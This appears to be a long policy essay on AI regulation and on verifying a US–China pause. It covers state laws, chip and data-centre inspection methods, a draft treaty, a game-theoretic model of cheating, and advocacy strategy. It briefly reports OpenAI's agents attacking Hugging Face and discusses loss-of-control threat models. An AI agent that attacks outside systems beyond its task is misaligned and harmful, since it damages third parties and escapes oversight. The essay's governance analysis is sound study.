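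The industry and the White House tried to override state AI laws and mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump signed an order that December to curtail state laws, but states led by both parties kept passing them, as Parekh observed. According to a memo by Public Citizen (2026), a group that campaigns for regulation, voters trust states over the federal government on AI regulation by more than three to one. Blocking state laws was also the least popular proposal in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

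Local governments have gone further than states. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in about three months of 2025.

### Victims or cost

The European law suggests that legislators act faster when they can picture the victim. A girl whose classmates share a fake nude of her knows she has been harmed, and so do her parents, but a man whose job application is rejected by a biased program will probably never find out that it was biased. An uncontrolled AI could harm everyone, but there is not yet a victim who can testify to a committee.

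Cost to industry could explain the same result. Few respectable companies sell nudification apps, so hardly anyone defended them, while the high-risk rules would have cost thousands of businesses money. To tell the two explanations apart, we need cases where only one of them could explain the result.

California Governor Gavin Newsom has twice vetoed a stricter AI bill and signed a milder one. After several teenagers who had confided in chatbots killed themselves, the state legislature passed two bills in 2025. Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk of suicide. He vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children away from chatbots that might foreseeably harm them, because he feared it would amount to a complete ban for minors. The other two bills concerned frontier AI, which had no such victims in 2024 or 2025. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB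 1047, which would have required safety precautions and made developers easier to sue, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure.

| Measure | Identifiable victims | Cost to industry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, US, 2025 | Yes | Low | Law |
| Ban on nudification apps, EU, 2026 | Yes | Low | Law |
| Chatbot suicide procedures, California, 2025 | Yes | Moderate | Law |
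| Wider limits on chatbots for children, California, 2025 | Yes | High | Veto |
| Disclosure by frontier developers, California, 2025 | No | Low | Law |
| Safety duties for frontier developers, California, 2024 | No | High | Veto |
| High-risk AI duties, EU | Few who know it | High | Delay |
| Local limits on data centres, US | Yes, the neighbours | High for each project | Adopted in many places |

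The ratings of cost are rough, and Newsom gave reasons other than cost for both vetoes. Even so, a measure's cost fits the results better than whether there were victims. Every low-cost measure in the table passed, with or without victims, and the stricter chatbot bill failed even though there were victims. Victims seem to affect how quickly a law passes and by what margin. SB 53 came a year after a failed attempt, while the European ban became law about seven months after the scandal.

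Data centres are the exception, since local governments have limited them at considerable cost to the industry. A town council isn't responsible for the stock market or the race with China, and a company can usually build somewhere else, so the council's decision does the country little harm. Congress could not assume the same of a national pause.

There are no identifiable victims to support the case for a pause, and it would cost the industry more than anything in the table. Its supporters could reduce that cost by limiting the pause to models above a stated capability, as Amodei's proposed law does. Opposition to data centres could also slow AI without anyone having to persuade others that we might lose control of it. But if people wanted the slowdown because of their electricity bills, it would last only until the companies built their own power stations.

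## Getting the United States and China to stop together

A US president considering a national pause has to think about what China will do, unlike a town council deciding whether to turn down a data centre. The strongest public AI models are American, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. If only one country stopped, the other could catch up or pull further ahead, so a lasting pause needs a reason that both governments find convincing. In 2026 the best-known reason came from the head of an American company, who was mainly addressing Americans.

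### Why one argument can work in Washington and fail in Beijing

In his September essay, Amodei addressed the fear that a slowdown would give China the lead. He urged the US government to tighten its controls on chip exports to China and to crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. If these measures held Chinese companies back, American companies could take more time without falling behind. This may reassure a US senator, but a Chinese official would see a proposal that China have fewer chips and that everyone then slow down.

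An argument designed for Beijing would face opposition in Washington. Chinese negotiators might ask for an end to the chip controls in return for a pause, and many members of Congress would see that trade as helping China catch up.

Even setting chips aside, a freeze would affect the two countries differently. If American companies are six months ahead when both countries stop, they will still be six months ahead when both start again, and China will have given up its chance to overtake them in the meantime. The United States, for its part, could lose its lead if China cheats.

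China can learn little about American motives from an offer to stop alone, because a US government that only wanted to stay ahead might make the same offer. The same problem arises between rival companies. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of motives, which is partly why Lifland wanted the United States to stop first. Inviting Chinese inspectors to visit American data centres would have a similar effect.

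### Two readings of the September calls

Chinese commentators mostly treated the calls as an attempt to contain China. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) interviewed several of them for the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua thought American companies had become nervous because Chinese models were improving fast. "No company will actually slow down," he said. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

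Li Yuhua made a more detailed case in *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), an essay whose title compares the American proposal to a famous banquet at which the hosts planned to murder their guest. Amodei had likened a limit on the speed of frontier AI to arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Li thought the logic was that America could slow down a little for safety as long as China did not close the gap. Li argued that if a joint slowdown depended on model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification, American industry standards could become the template for international rules that bind China. If China refused, Americans could accuse it of shirking its responsibility for global safety.

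This reading has some support, since Amodei asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay. Li also pointed out that Anthropic had promised in April to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's computing technology, which is hard to reconcile with wanting less AI. Ma's prediction was partly wrong, because OpenAI stopped running its strongest models four days after his remarks appeared and Anthropic later put off a training run. American motives also don't determine whether the danger is real. If advanced models are hard to control, Chinese ones will be too, whatever Amodei hoped to gain by saying so.

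The Chinese government was more guarded than the commentators. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, responded to the calls by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and asking for open and inclusive development. He neither endorsed a slowdown nor rejected one outright.

American officials thought a slowdown would help China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed the importance of staying ahead. President Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). European governments also said that halting AI was not an option.

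Each side thought the other would gain from a slowdown, partly because they had different slowdowns in mind. Johnson was thinking of a moratorium that bound Americans while China carried on, whereas Ma and Li were thinking of one that bound China and left the chip controls in place. A proposal that specified who would stop and what would happen to the chip controls would remove some of this disagreement and show how much remained.

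The closeness of the race strengthens both fears. Qi cited the *2026 Stanford AI Index Report*, which put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. An American can see such a small gap as proof that the US has no time to spare, while a Chinese reader can see it as the reason Americans suddenly want everyone to stop.

### Chinese officials and scientists who share the concern

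Some of the most respected AI scientists in China have been warning about loss of control for years. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and winner of the Turing Award, met Bengio, Russell and others in Beijing. They agreed in a joint statement on red lines that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Two years later Anthropic described a danger close to this one, which it called recursive self-improvement. Yao would be hard to dismiss as a lobbyist for American companies.

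Senior politicians have used similar language. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver cannot safely accelerate without being sure of the brakes. That April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. After the September 2026 summit, Diao Daming of Renmin University told Chinese state radio that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage the pace and direction of AI and keep it under human control.

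Diao's mention of pace is notable because Amodei used the same word. But none of these statements commits China to slowing down, and a government can sincerely want a way to slow AI development while it is still speeding it up. The statements could help bring about a pause mainly because of who made them. An official in Beijing who distrusts everything Anthropic publishes might believe Yao, just as an American senator who distrusts Beijing might believe METR. If Chinese and American scientists ran the same tests on the same model and published the same result, neither government would have to rely on the other's experts.

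### At the United Nations

World leaders discussed the danger in New York in the week before the Trump–Xi summit ended. On 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that AI safeguards were "unravelling" and referred to the attack on Hugging Face. The same day, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 governments in declaring that people must keep control of AI. Over the next two days, Secretary-General António Guterres used his farewell address to call for "responsible pacing", the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

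On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre welcomed the calls but wanted every country to require licences for AI companies, make executives criminally liable for significant harm and halt development of recursive self-improvement.

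The week made it common knowledge that many governments were worried. It did less to bring about a pause, because the 22 countries cannot stop a training run in California or Hangzhou. Their main leverage is access to their markets, which Aguirre wanted them to deny to companies that fail basic safety requirements.

### What the two presidents have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After their meeting in Beijing in May, Fudan University's centre for AI governance thought the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, expected that the two leaders might cooperate on the most dangerous risks but not agree on a sweeping slowdown.

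The September summit's result was narrower still. The seventh of eight agreed points in Xinhua's list sets up an AI dialogue, with its next session in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quoted Xi as wanting AI to remain "under human control" and Trump as intending to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is".

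The two governments used different names for the subject. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News. China's list has only "artificial intelligence", and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American wording. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, but a reader could easily conclude from the phrase "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the governments were discussing the ban on superintelligence that campaigners want.

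In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The talks involve no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Neither government has said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

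The channel could still be useful. If an American agent attacked a Chinese power company by accident, a quick call might keep China from treating it as an act of war. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face after Hugging Face did.

After the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent announced that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in 2024, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Both governments can easily accept the reason for it, since no leader wants a machine to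 start a war, and agreeing requires little of them. But the understanding gives them no way to check whether a human officer is making the decision or just approving whatever the machine suggests.

### What inspectors would have to check

Both countries would give up a lot by pausing frontier AI, so each would want proof that the other had stopped. Inspectors would start by counting chips. Very few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and later check that it was where its owner said. They would only need to check a random sample. If 1% of the chips on a country's list were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. Random checks can't find chips that were never on the list, such as those smuggled in or made in a secret factory. To find those, inspectors would have to compare the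 records of chip makers, memory suppliers and buyers.

Large data centres are easier to find than chips. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type from 2023, needs roughly 140 megawatts, including power for cooling and other equipment. Satellites can detect its buildings, power lines and waste heat. A thousand of these chips need only about 1.4 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories use, so a search from above would probably miss them.

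Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for, because most proposals allow serving customers but not training a stronger model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a record of the model they are working on. The developer would then show how it had trained the model, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of the training to check that they got the same result. A developer would struggle to fake this, but the inspectors would be handling a company's most valuable secrets, so the two countries would need a computer that both trusted not to leak them.

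A simpler method is for inspectors to cut or slow the connections between small groups of chips and check that nobody has restored them. Large training runs need very fast connections between chips, while a chatbot can still answer customers from small groups. The method works until researchers learn to train well over slow connections.

Research is the hardest thing to check. A better training method may fit in a few pages of code, and a few people can develop it with a small number of chips. Inspectors could interview researchers, protect those who report violations, and watch for scientists who suddenly stop publishing, but they would still miss some work. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which may help inspectors. A secret project that replaces human researchers with thousands of AI systems needs chips and electricity to run them, and inspectors know how to look for both.

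Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed verification methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Many of the ideal technical tools did not exist yet, but they thought that greater access, such as letting inspectors into data centres, could often make up for this. Their feasibility ratings assume political will like that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US government reorganised airport security and created a new department within about a year. A high rating therefore means that governments could make a method work if they were badly frightened. The ratings do not estimate how likely governments are to become that frightened.

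### A draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and other colleagues at the institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop dangerous advances in AI while people kept using existing systems. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and would limit further training of a finished model to 10²³. Developers could do runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ if they declared them and accepted oversight. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, or 20 times the limit for a training run.

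The draft agreement would require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to register it and keep it in a monitored facility. Two ordinary servers hold that many chips and together cost about half a million dollars, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies. Inspectors would track chips from the factory onwards and check how they are used. A country that suspected an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection. The draft would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as research on training large models across scattered chips.

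To see why the limit is so low, suppose someone hides 16 H100s and runs them at 40% of their top speed. The chips would perform about 2 × 10²³ calculations a year and take about five years to reach 10²⁴. But each year, researchers have been finding ways to get the same result with about a third of the computation. If that continued, a year's work on the hidden chips would be equivalent to about 6 × 10²³ of today's calculations after one year of progress and 1.8 × 10²⁴ after two. To keep cheating equally slow, the coalition would have to cut the smallest cluster size it monitors to about a third each year, from 16 chips to five and then to two, and before long it would have to inspect gaming computers.

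The restrictions on research are meant to prevent this. If they worked perfectly, the threshold could stay at 16. If they only halved the rate at which methods improve, coalition officials would still have to lower it, but more slowly. The research restrictions are the hardest part of the agreement to check, and how well they work determines how long the parts that are easier to check remain useful.

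Scher and his colleagues thought their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, though advances in AI could weaken it. They also admitted that the political will for such an agreement "does not yet exist". The draft can still show a sceptical official exactly what a pause would involve, and if a frightening event makes an agreement politically possible, negotiators will have a text to start from.

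### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, summarised in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), gives the two governments more time. Under it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They keep developing AI until 2035, pause at about the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training takes place in audited clusters. Developers also make their research transparent.

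The 2025 draft would stop development far below the level of today's models, while Plan A would let models become much stronger first. AI companies and their customers would gain more under Plan A, and researchers would have strong models to study during the five-year pause. But Plan A assumes that both governments can hold development back for six years and then stop it at the right point. A model as good as the top human experts would be excellent at AI research, so a country that cheated in 2036 could make much faster progress than one that cheated today.

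### Why secret progress gets faster while both sides comply

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asked how long such an agreement could last. In his model, both countries stop improving their AI systems but keep adding chips for other uses. Total computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples every year. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, he assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research. Research capacity therefore doubles every year.

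One country starts six months behind the other. It makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader, through publications, leaks or distillation. Learning from the leader provides about 81% of its initial progress in the model. When the leader stops, the follower soon has less left to copy, and it slows down as it gets closer. If the follower's own speed stayed constant, it would catch up after

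ln(1 + u) / δ months,

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the initial ratio of copying to the follower's own research. When u is about 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead. Gan's full model also has the follower take 12 months to close a six-month gap, a figure he took from the AI Futures Project.

At first, then, the leader has 12 months to notice that the follower is cheating and start again. A year into the pause it has only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because the follower could put many more chips to work on closing the same gap. If the countries had agreed at the outset that catching a cheat within ten months was good enough, inspectors could meet that standard a year later and still catch the cheat too late.

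Gan then treats the agreement as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 0.6 if it waits while the other races ahead. A country that inspectors catch in time gets 1, because its rival starts racing too. The countries pay for inspections, and faster detection costs more. If w is the number of months in which detection would be early enough, inspectors deter cheating when they would find a secret programme, on average, within

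w / ln((3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)) = w / 0.383 months.

Inspectors do not have to be certain of finding cheating to deter it, because a moderate chance of losing the benefits of cooperation is enough. On Gan's assumed costs, however, neither country will pay for inspections that find cheating in less than 18 months on average, because they would cost more than the 1.5 that each country gains from the pause.

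| Time since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up | Slowest average detection that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12 months | 31 months |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18.9 months | 6.9 months | 18 months |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | 15 months |

After 18.9 months, the inspections needed to prevent cheating cost more than the agreement is worth, and the pause breaks down. Halving the cost of inspections extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible. The pause can last 25.5 months if the follower also commits to doing as much safety research as the leader and inspectors can verify this. In every version, both countries may still race, because each will race if it expects the other to.

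Plan A's pause is to last 60 months, far longer than any of these. But the dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration, so they don't show that Plan A would fail. He had no evidence for how much each country values control over AI, for example. He also assumed that the leader could benefit from cheating only if the cheating went undetected for 12 months, and a shorter period would end the agreement sooner. And he counted the resources that inspections would use but left out the military secrets a country might give away by admitting inspectors. Political scientists have used that danger to explain why arms control is so rare.

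Gan also makes an assumption that works in the opposite direction, which is that the leader loses its position once the follower passes the level where the leader stopped. But in his example, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, even if it waited the full three years of a planned pause while the follower cheated. Cheating would therefore benefit the follower as much as he assumes only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for instance in a cyberwar.

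Even if cheating isn't worth the risk, a government that tries it may succeed. At the start of Gan's pause, inspections just good enough to deter a rational government would miss 68% of secret advances until it was too late. To cut that to 10%, the countries would need about six times as much inspection, which is more than three times what they would be willing to pay for. The risk of missing an advance may be tolerable if the cheat gains only a commercial advantage, but not if one uncontrolled AI could ruin everybody.

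The problem does not depend on Gan's payoffs. Suppose the world's stock of chips doubles every year, inspectors always miss 1% of it, and twice as many chips do the same secret work in half the time.

| Year | World stock of chips | Hidden chips | Time for a secret advance at that year's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 100,000 | 24 months |
| 2 | 20 million | 200,000 | 12 months |
| 3 | 40 million | 400,000 | 6 months |
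| 4 | 80 million | 800,000 | 3 months |

Inspectors who always take nine months to find the hidden chips would find them in time in the first two years but too late in the third. To keep the secret team's time at 24 months, inspectors would have to halve each year the share of chips that is hidden. If the team also needed two-thirds less computation each year, as in the draft agreement's calculation, the 24 months would shrink to four after one year.

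Negotiators could slow this down by limiting chip production as well as chip use. If the total stock stayed at 10 million chips, the number hidden would stay at 100,000. But chip makers and their customers would lose a lot of money, and the two governments would have to extend the agreement to factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

### Whether verification or a shared reason comes first

Verification sometimes made an agreement possible between governments that did not trust each other. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from far away. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted about seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Fear of nuclear war gave both governments a reason to ban either kind of test,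 so the scope of the ban depended largely on what they could check. By 1972, American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos, and the first agreement to limit strategic missiles relied on those satellites.

Gan's model supports this view. Its two governments do not trust each other at all, but they cooperate because inspections make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. Cheaper inspections let them cooperate for longer.

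The test ban is also good evidence for the opposite view. American, British and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating a ban since 1958, but they completed the limited treaty only in August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought their countries close to nuclear war. Methods of detecting tests had improved somewhat in that time, but the leaders' fear had grown far more. Scher and Thiergart likewise assume, in their discussion of September 11, that the motive must exist before anybody builds most of the verification.

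Under Gan's formulas, a joint pause is much harder to sustain if a government doesn't believe that racing is more dangerous than pausing. Suppose it puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% either way. It would then gain only 0.6 from a joint pause instead of 1.5, all of it money saved on development. It would also have more to gain by cheating, because it would no longer think that cheating adds to the danger. To deter it, inspectors would have to work nearly three times as fast as before, but the government would pay for only two-fifths as much inspection. The agreement would fail on the first day unless inspections cost about a quarter of what Gan assumes.

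Both governments have to accept an agreement, so the less worried one decides whether it can begin. It helps little if American officials become frightened while Chinese officials still see a pause as an attempt to contain China, or if Xi wants to slow AI development while Trump thinks the danger is a hoax.

Each government therefore probably needs a reason to pause first, though the two reasons can differ. One government might fear losing control of its own models and the other might fear a surprise attack by its rival's models, and both would gain from a pause they could check. A small shared worry can also be enough for small steps. The fear of an accident was enough for an alert channel, which required little of either side and no inspections.

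Much of the technical work on verification can start without any agreement. American and Chinese engineers can each test ways of monitoring chips in their own data centres, and invite the other side to try to fool them. This would make verification easier, so a weaker reason would be enough to justify it. Developing and installing the equipment takes years, but fear after a crisis may last only months, so engineers who wait until both presidents are frightened may not finish before the fear fades.

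## Asking for what is needed or for what can pass

Engineers who build inspection equipment before any treaty exists are betting that an agreement nobody could reach today will become possible later. By contrast, many people who worry about AI would prefer a halt but conclude that no government will order one, so they ask for incident reports or embedded evaluators instead. If enough of them do this, legislators never hear the experts they trust most ask for a halt, and it fails to pass partly because so many people assumed it would.

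### What people mean by "infeasible"

In *Political Feasibility* (2012), the philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith proposed two tests of feasibility. The first rules out any outcome that conflicts with a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics. The second ranks the remaining outcomes by how likely people are to achieve them if they try. Soft constraints, such as institutions, money and public opinion, lower the chance of success, but people can change them.

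An AI treaty faces some constraints that can't change. For instance, no treaty can leave the United States and China each ahead of the other. But most of the obstacles people cite can change. Trump's opinion of AI risk, the low priority voters give it, antitrust law and the shortage of inspection equipment could all be different in five years. Someone who says that Congress will never pass a pause is making a forecast, and ought to be willing to give a probability.

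Feasibility also depends on who is trying. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, gives the example of a health bill before the US Senate. A senator can make it more likely to pass just by voting for it, while campaigners may need a lot of time and money to win that vote. Silva counts other people's reluctance as a constraint on what someone can do, but not the person's own. By this standard, a president can't call a pause infeasible on the grounds that he would veto it.

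Gilabert (2017) argues in *Justice and Feasibility* that an attempt can fail at three points. Workers who want a raise have to decide to strike, keep the strike going, and get the money. Similarly, a government has to decide on a pause and keep to it for years, and the pause has to reduce the danger. People who call a pause infeasible often mean only that no government will decide on one. Persuasion might change that, but it wouldn't help a government catch cheats once the pause is under way.

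In *Feasibility Four Ways*, Hamlin (2017) objects that this kind of definition depends heavily on what counts as "trying". A group that mentions a pause in the last paragraph of a paper on chip security has hardly tried for one, so its failure is poor evidence about what a real attempt would achieve. Hamlin also points out that two actions may each be feasible but not both together. An advocacy group that gets half an hour with a senator can argue for a pause or explain a bill on incident reporting, but probably can't do both well.

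Gilabert wants to avoid both naive idealism and a "conservative realism" that treats changeable conditions as fixed. He suggests keeping the better outcome as a goal while it is out of reach, and looking for steps that would bring it closer. Scher and his colleagues took a similar approach when they published a draft treaty while admitting that the political will for it did not exist.

### Whether bold demands change what can pass

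The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can propose without ridicule or serious risk to their re-election. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. He ordered policies from least free to most free and observed that only a set of neighbouring policies was politically acceptable at any time. The window can move along this line, widen or narrow.

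Lehman (2009), the think tank's president, wrote that policy usually follows political change, which follows social change, and that politicians rarely move the Overton window by themselves. Prohibition had a social movement behind it, but not one strong enough to sustain the policy. This account is more cautious than that of campaigners, who often talk as if they could move the window by asking for something extreme. Lehman was correcting the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who had said on television that politicians move the window. Hardin lists Beck among the first people to sign the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence.

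In six survey experiments, *Centrist by Comparison* found that extreme proposals made mainstream policies on the same side look more centrist, which increased support for those policies. This suggests that a loud demand for a ban could help a bill on incident reporting. But survey respondents have less at stake than senators do, and the experiments don't show that the ban itself becomes more likely.

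Politicians did begin to propose more in 2026. On 3 September Bernie Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Five days later, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in the United States and Britain. Campaigners who had spent three years asking for a halt could reasonably take some credit, but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face less than two months before Sanders's announcement, and nobody can separate the effect of the campaign from that of the attack.

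Policies on AI differ in several ways at once, so picturing them on a line can also mislead. A senator who would never consider a pause on training may be willing to restrict chip exports or ban data centres near homes. Someone who wants a policy that can pass may do better with a different kind of restriction than with a weaker pause.

### A small chance of a large gain

Suppose policy A would remove 50% of a risk and has a 5% chance of adoption, while policy B would remove 5% of it and has a 60% chance. We can compare them by multiplying the two numbers for each policy. The percentages in the last column are shares of the original risk.

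| Policy | Risk removed if adopted | Chance of adoption | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| B | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| A, after open advocacy | 50% | 8% | 4% |

B looks better if A's chance is 5%, but A is better if open advocacy would raise that chance to 8%. The two are equal when A's chance is 6%, so the choice depends on whether advocacy can add a single percentage point. No poll or historical record lets anyone tell a 5% chance of a new kind of law from a 6% chance.

 

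These totals can still mislead a group deciding how to use its own staff, because they don't show how much the group's work would change each chance. If B has a 60% chance whether or not the group helps, working on B achieves nothing. A removes ten times as much risk as B, so raising A's chance by a tenth of a percentage point is worth as much as raising B's by a full point. The group should prefer B only if it can raise B's chance by more than ten times as much as A's. That may well be the case when B is already a bill with sponsors and A is only a slogan.

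Asking for A can also change B's chance of passing. In the example, open advocacy raises A's chance from 5% to 8%, which adds 1.5 points of expected reduction. If the demand annoyed legislators and turned them against B, B's chance would have to fall from 60% to 30% to cancel that gain. If the survey experiments are a good guide, B's chance would rise instead. But a loud campaign could make A one party's cause and lower its chance from 5% to 4%, which would lose half a point.

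Gilabert discusses a similar choice between demanding a 20% raise, which strikers are unlikely to get, and a 10% raise, which they are very likely to get. He thinks workers in severe poverty have good reason to settle for 10%, while better-off workers can more easily risk demanding 20%. The case for settling is weaker with AI. A 10% raise pays for food, but someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% would still put it at 38% after policy B, compared with 20% after policy A.

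### Committing now to stop later

A conditional pause is an attempt to get much of A's benefit with a better chance of adoption. One example is the scheme whose legal risks Felstead examined. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set it out in 2023 in five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
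2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and holds it back. The developer does the same with similar models, restricts access to any already on sale, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

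A commitment to pause only if a model proves too dangerous is attractive mainly because nobody has to give anything up today. Few people will dispute that a company should not build a model that is too dangerous. Researchers can study stronger models in the meantime, and development stops when the evidence for stopping is clearest. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

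That agreement is less useful than it looks, because each expert could decide privately what "sufficiently" means. Alaga and Schuett call the danger threshold one of the most important and most difficult parts of their scheme, and they leave it open. Companies will stop constantly and soon abandon the scheme if the threshold is too low, and a dangerous model will pass if it is too high. They also leave open which models count as "similar", which determines how much a competitor has to stop. By default, nobody enforces the scheme, and firmer agreements raise antitrust problems.

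A voluntary condition can also weaken when it starts to matter. In August, soon after OpenAI said that Astra might have reached its "Critical" level, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether a model had reached such a level. Bilge was writing for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban and so has a reason to stress the failures of milder policies. Still, a company that writes the threshold, runs the tests and employs the judges can change all three. A law would prevent this, but the conditional pause would then have to get through Congress and would lose much of its advantage over A.

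### Saying openly that it should stop

Supporters of an outright ban avoid the problem of thresholds by asking for something simple. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence does not mention test scores or computing limits. Its signatories include five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry. In a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, one signatory called prevention the common-sense response to a risk of extinction and saw no reason to expect the industry to stop taking that risk.

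Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. This is true of any government that believes its own AI would do so, but a government that expects to keep control of its AI will see a large prize and be tempted to cheat on a treaty. In September, he urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot in a TIME article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). The accidents of that summer give him some support, since they led to repairs and short stops but no general halt.

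Some advocates of a ban also think it is dishonest to ask for less than one wants. In 2023 the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy and a co-author, Gabe, wrote that they had often heard people in AI safety argue that stopping progress towards human-level AI would be great but is infeasible, so one should argue for something milder and be tactical about one's real view. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something false. They told anyone who felt stuck in the Overton window, the range of views considered acceptable in public, that "YOU ARE the Overton window".

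They also thought the tactic was self-defeating. Suppose 60 of 100 experts privately want a halt and only 10 say so. A legislator who asks around will conclude that a halt is a fringe idea. The 10 will look like cranks, and the other 50 will have more reason to keep quiet. Leahy and Gabe reported that people had often told them they were a minority voice for this reason.

One reader of the essay pointed out that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide that they'd prefer $20. Another suspected that many of the supposed liars just didn't agree that all progress should stop, and worried that people would start to treat sincere disagreement as secret dishonesty. A third, who worked in animal advocacy, doubted that other social movements would have achieved anything without compromise.

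The comparison with the minimum wage doesn't cover every case. One reader recalled a Senate hearing in May 2023, at which Senator Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, told the senators that Altman had not said what he feared most. Altman then said that his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world". The senators wanted him to tell them how large the danger was, not to campaign for anything, and his answer didn't tell them.

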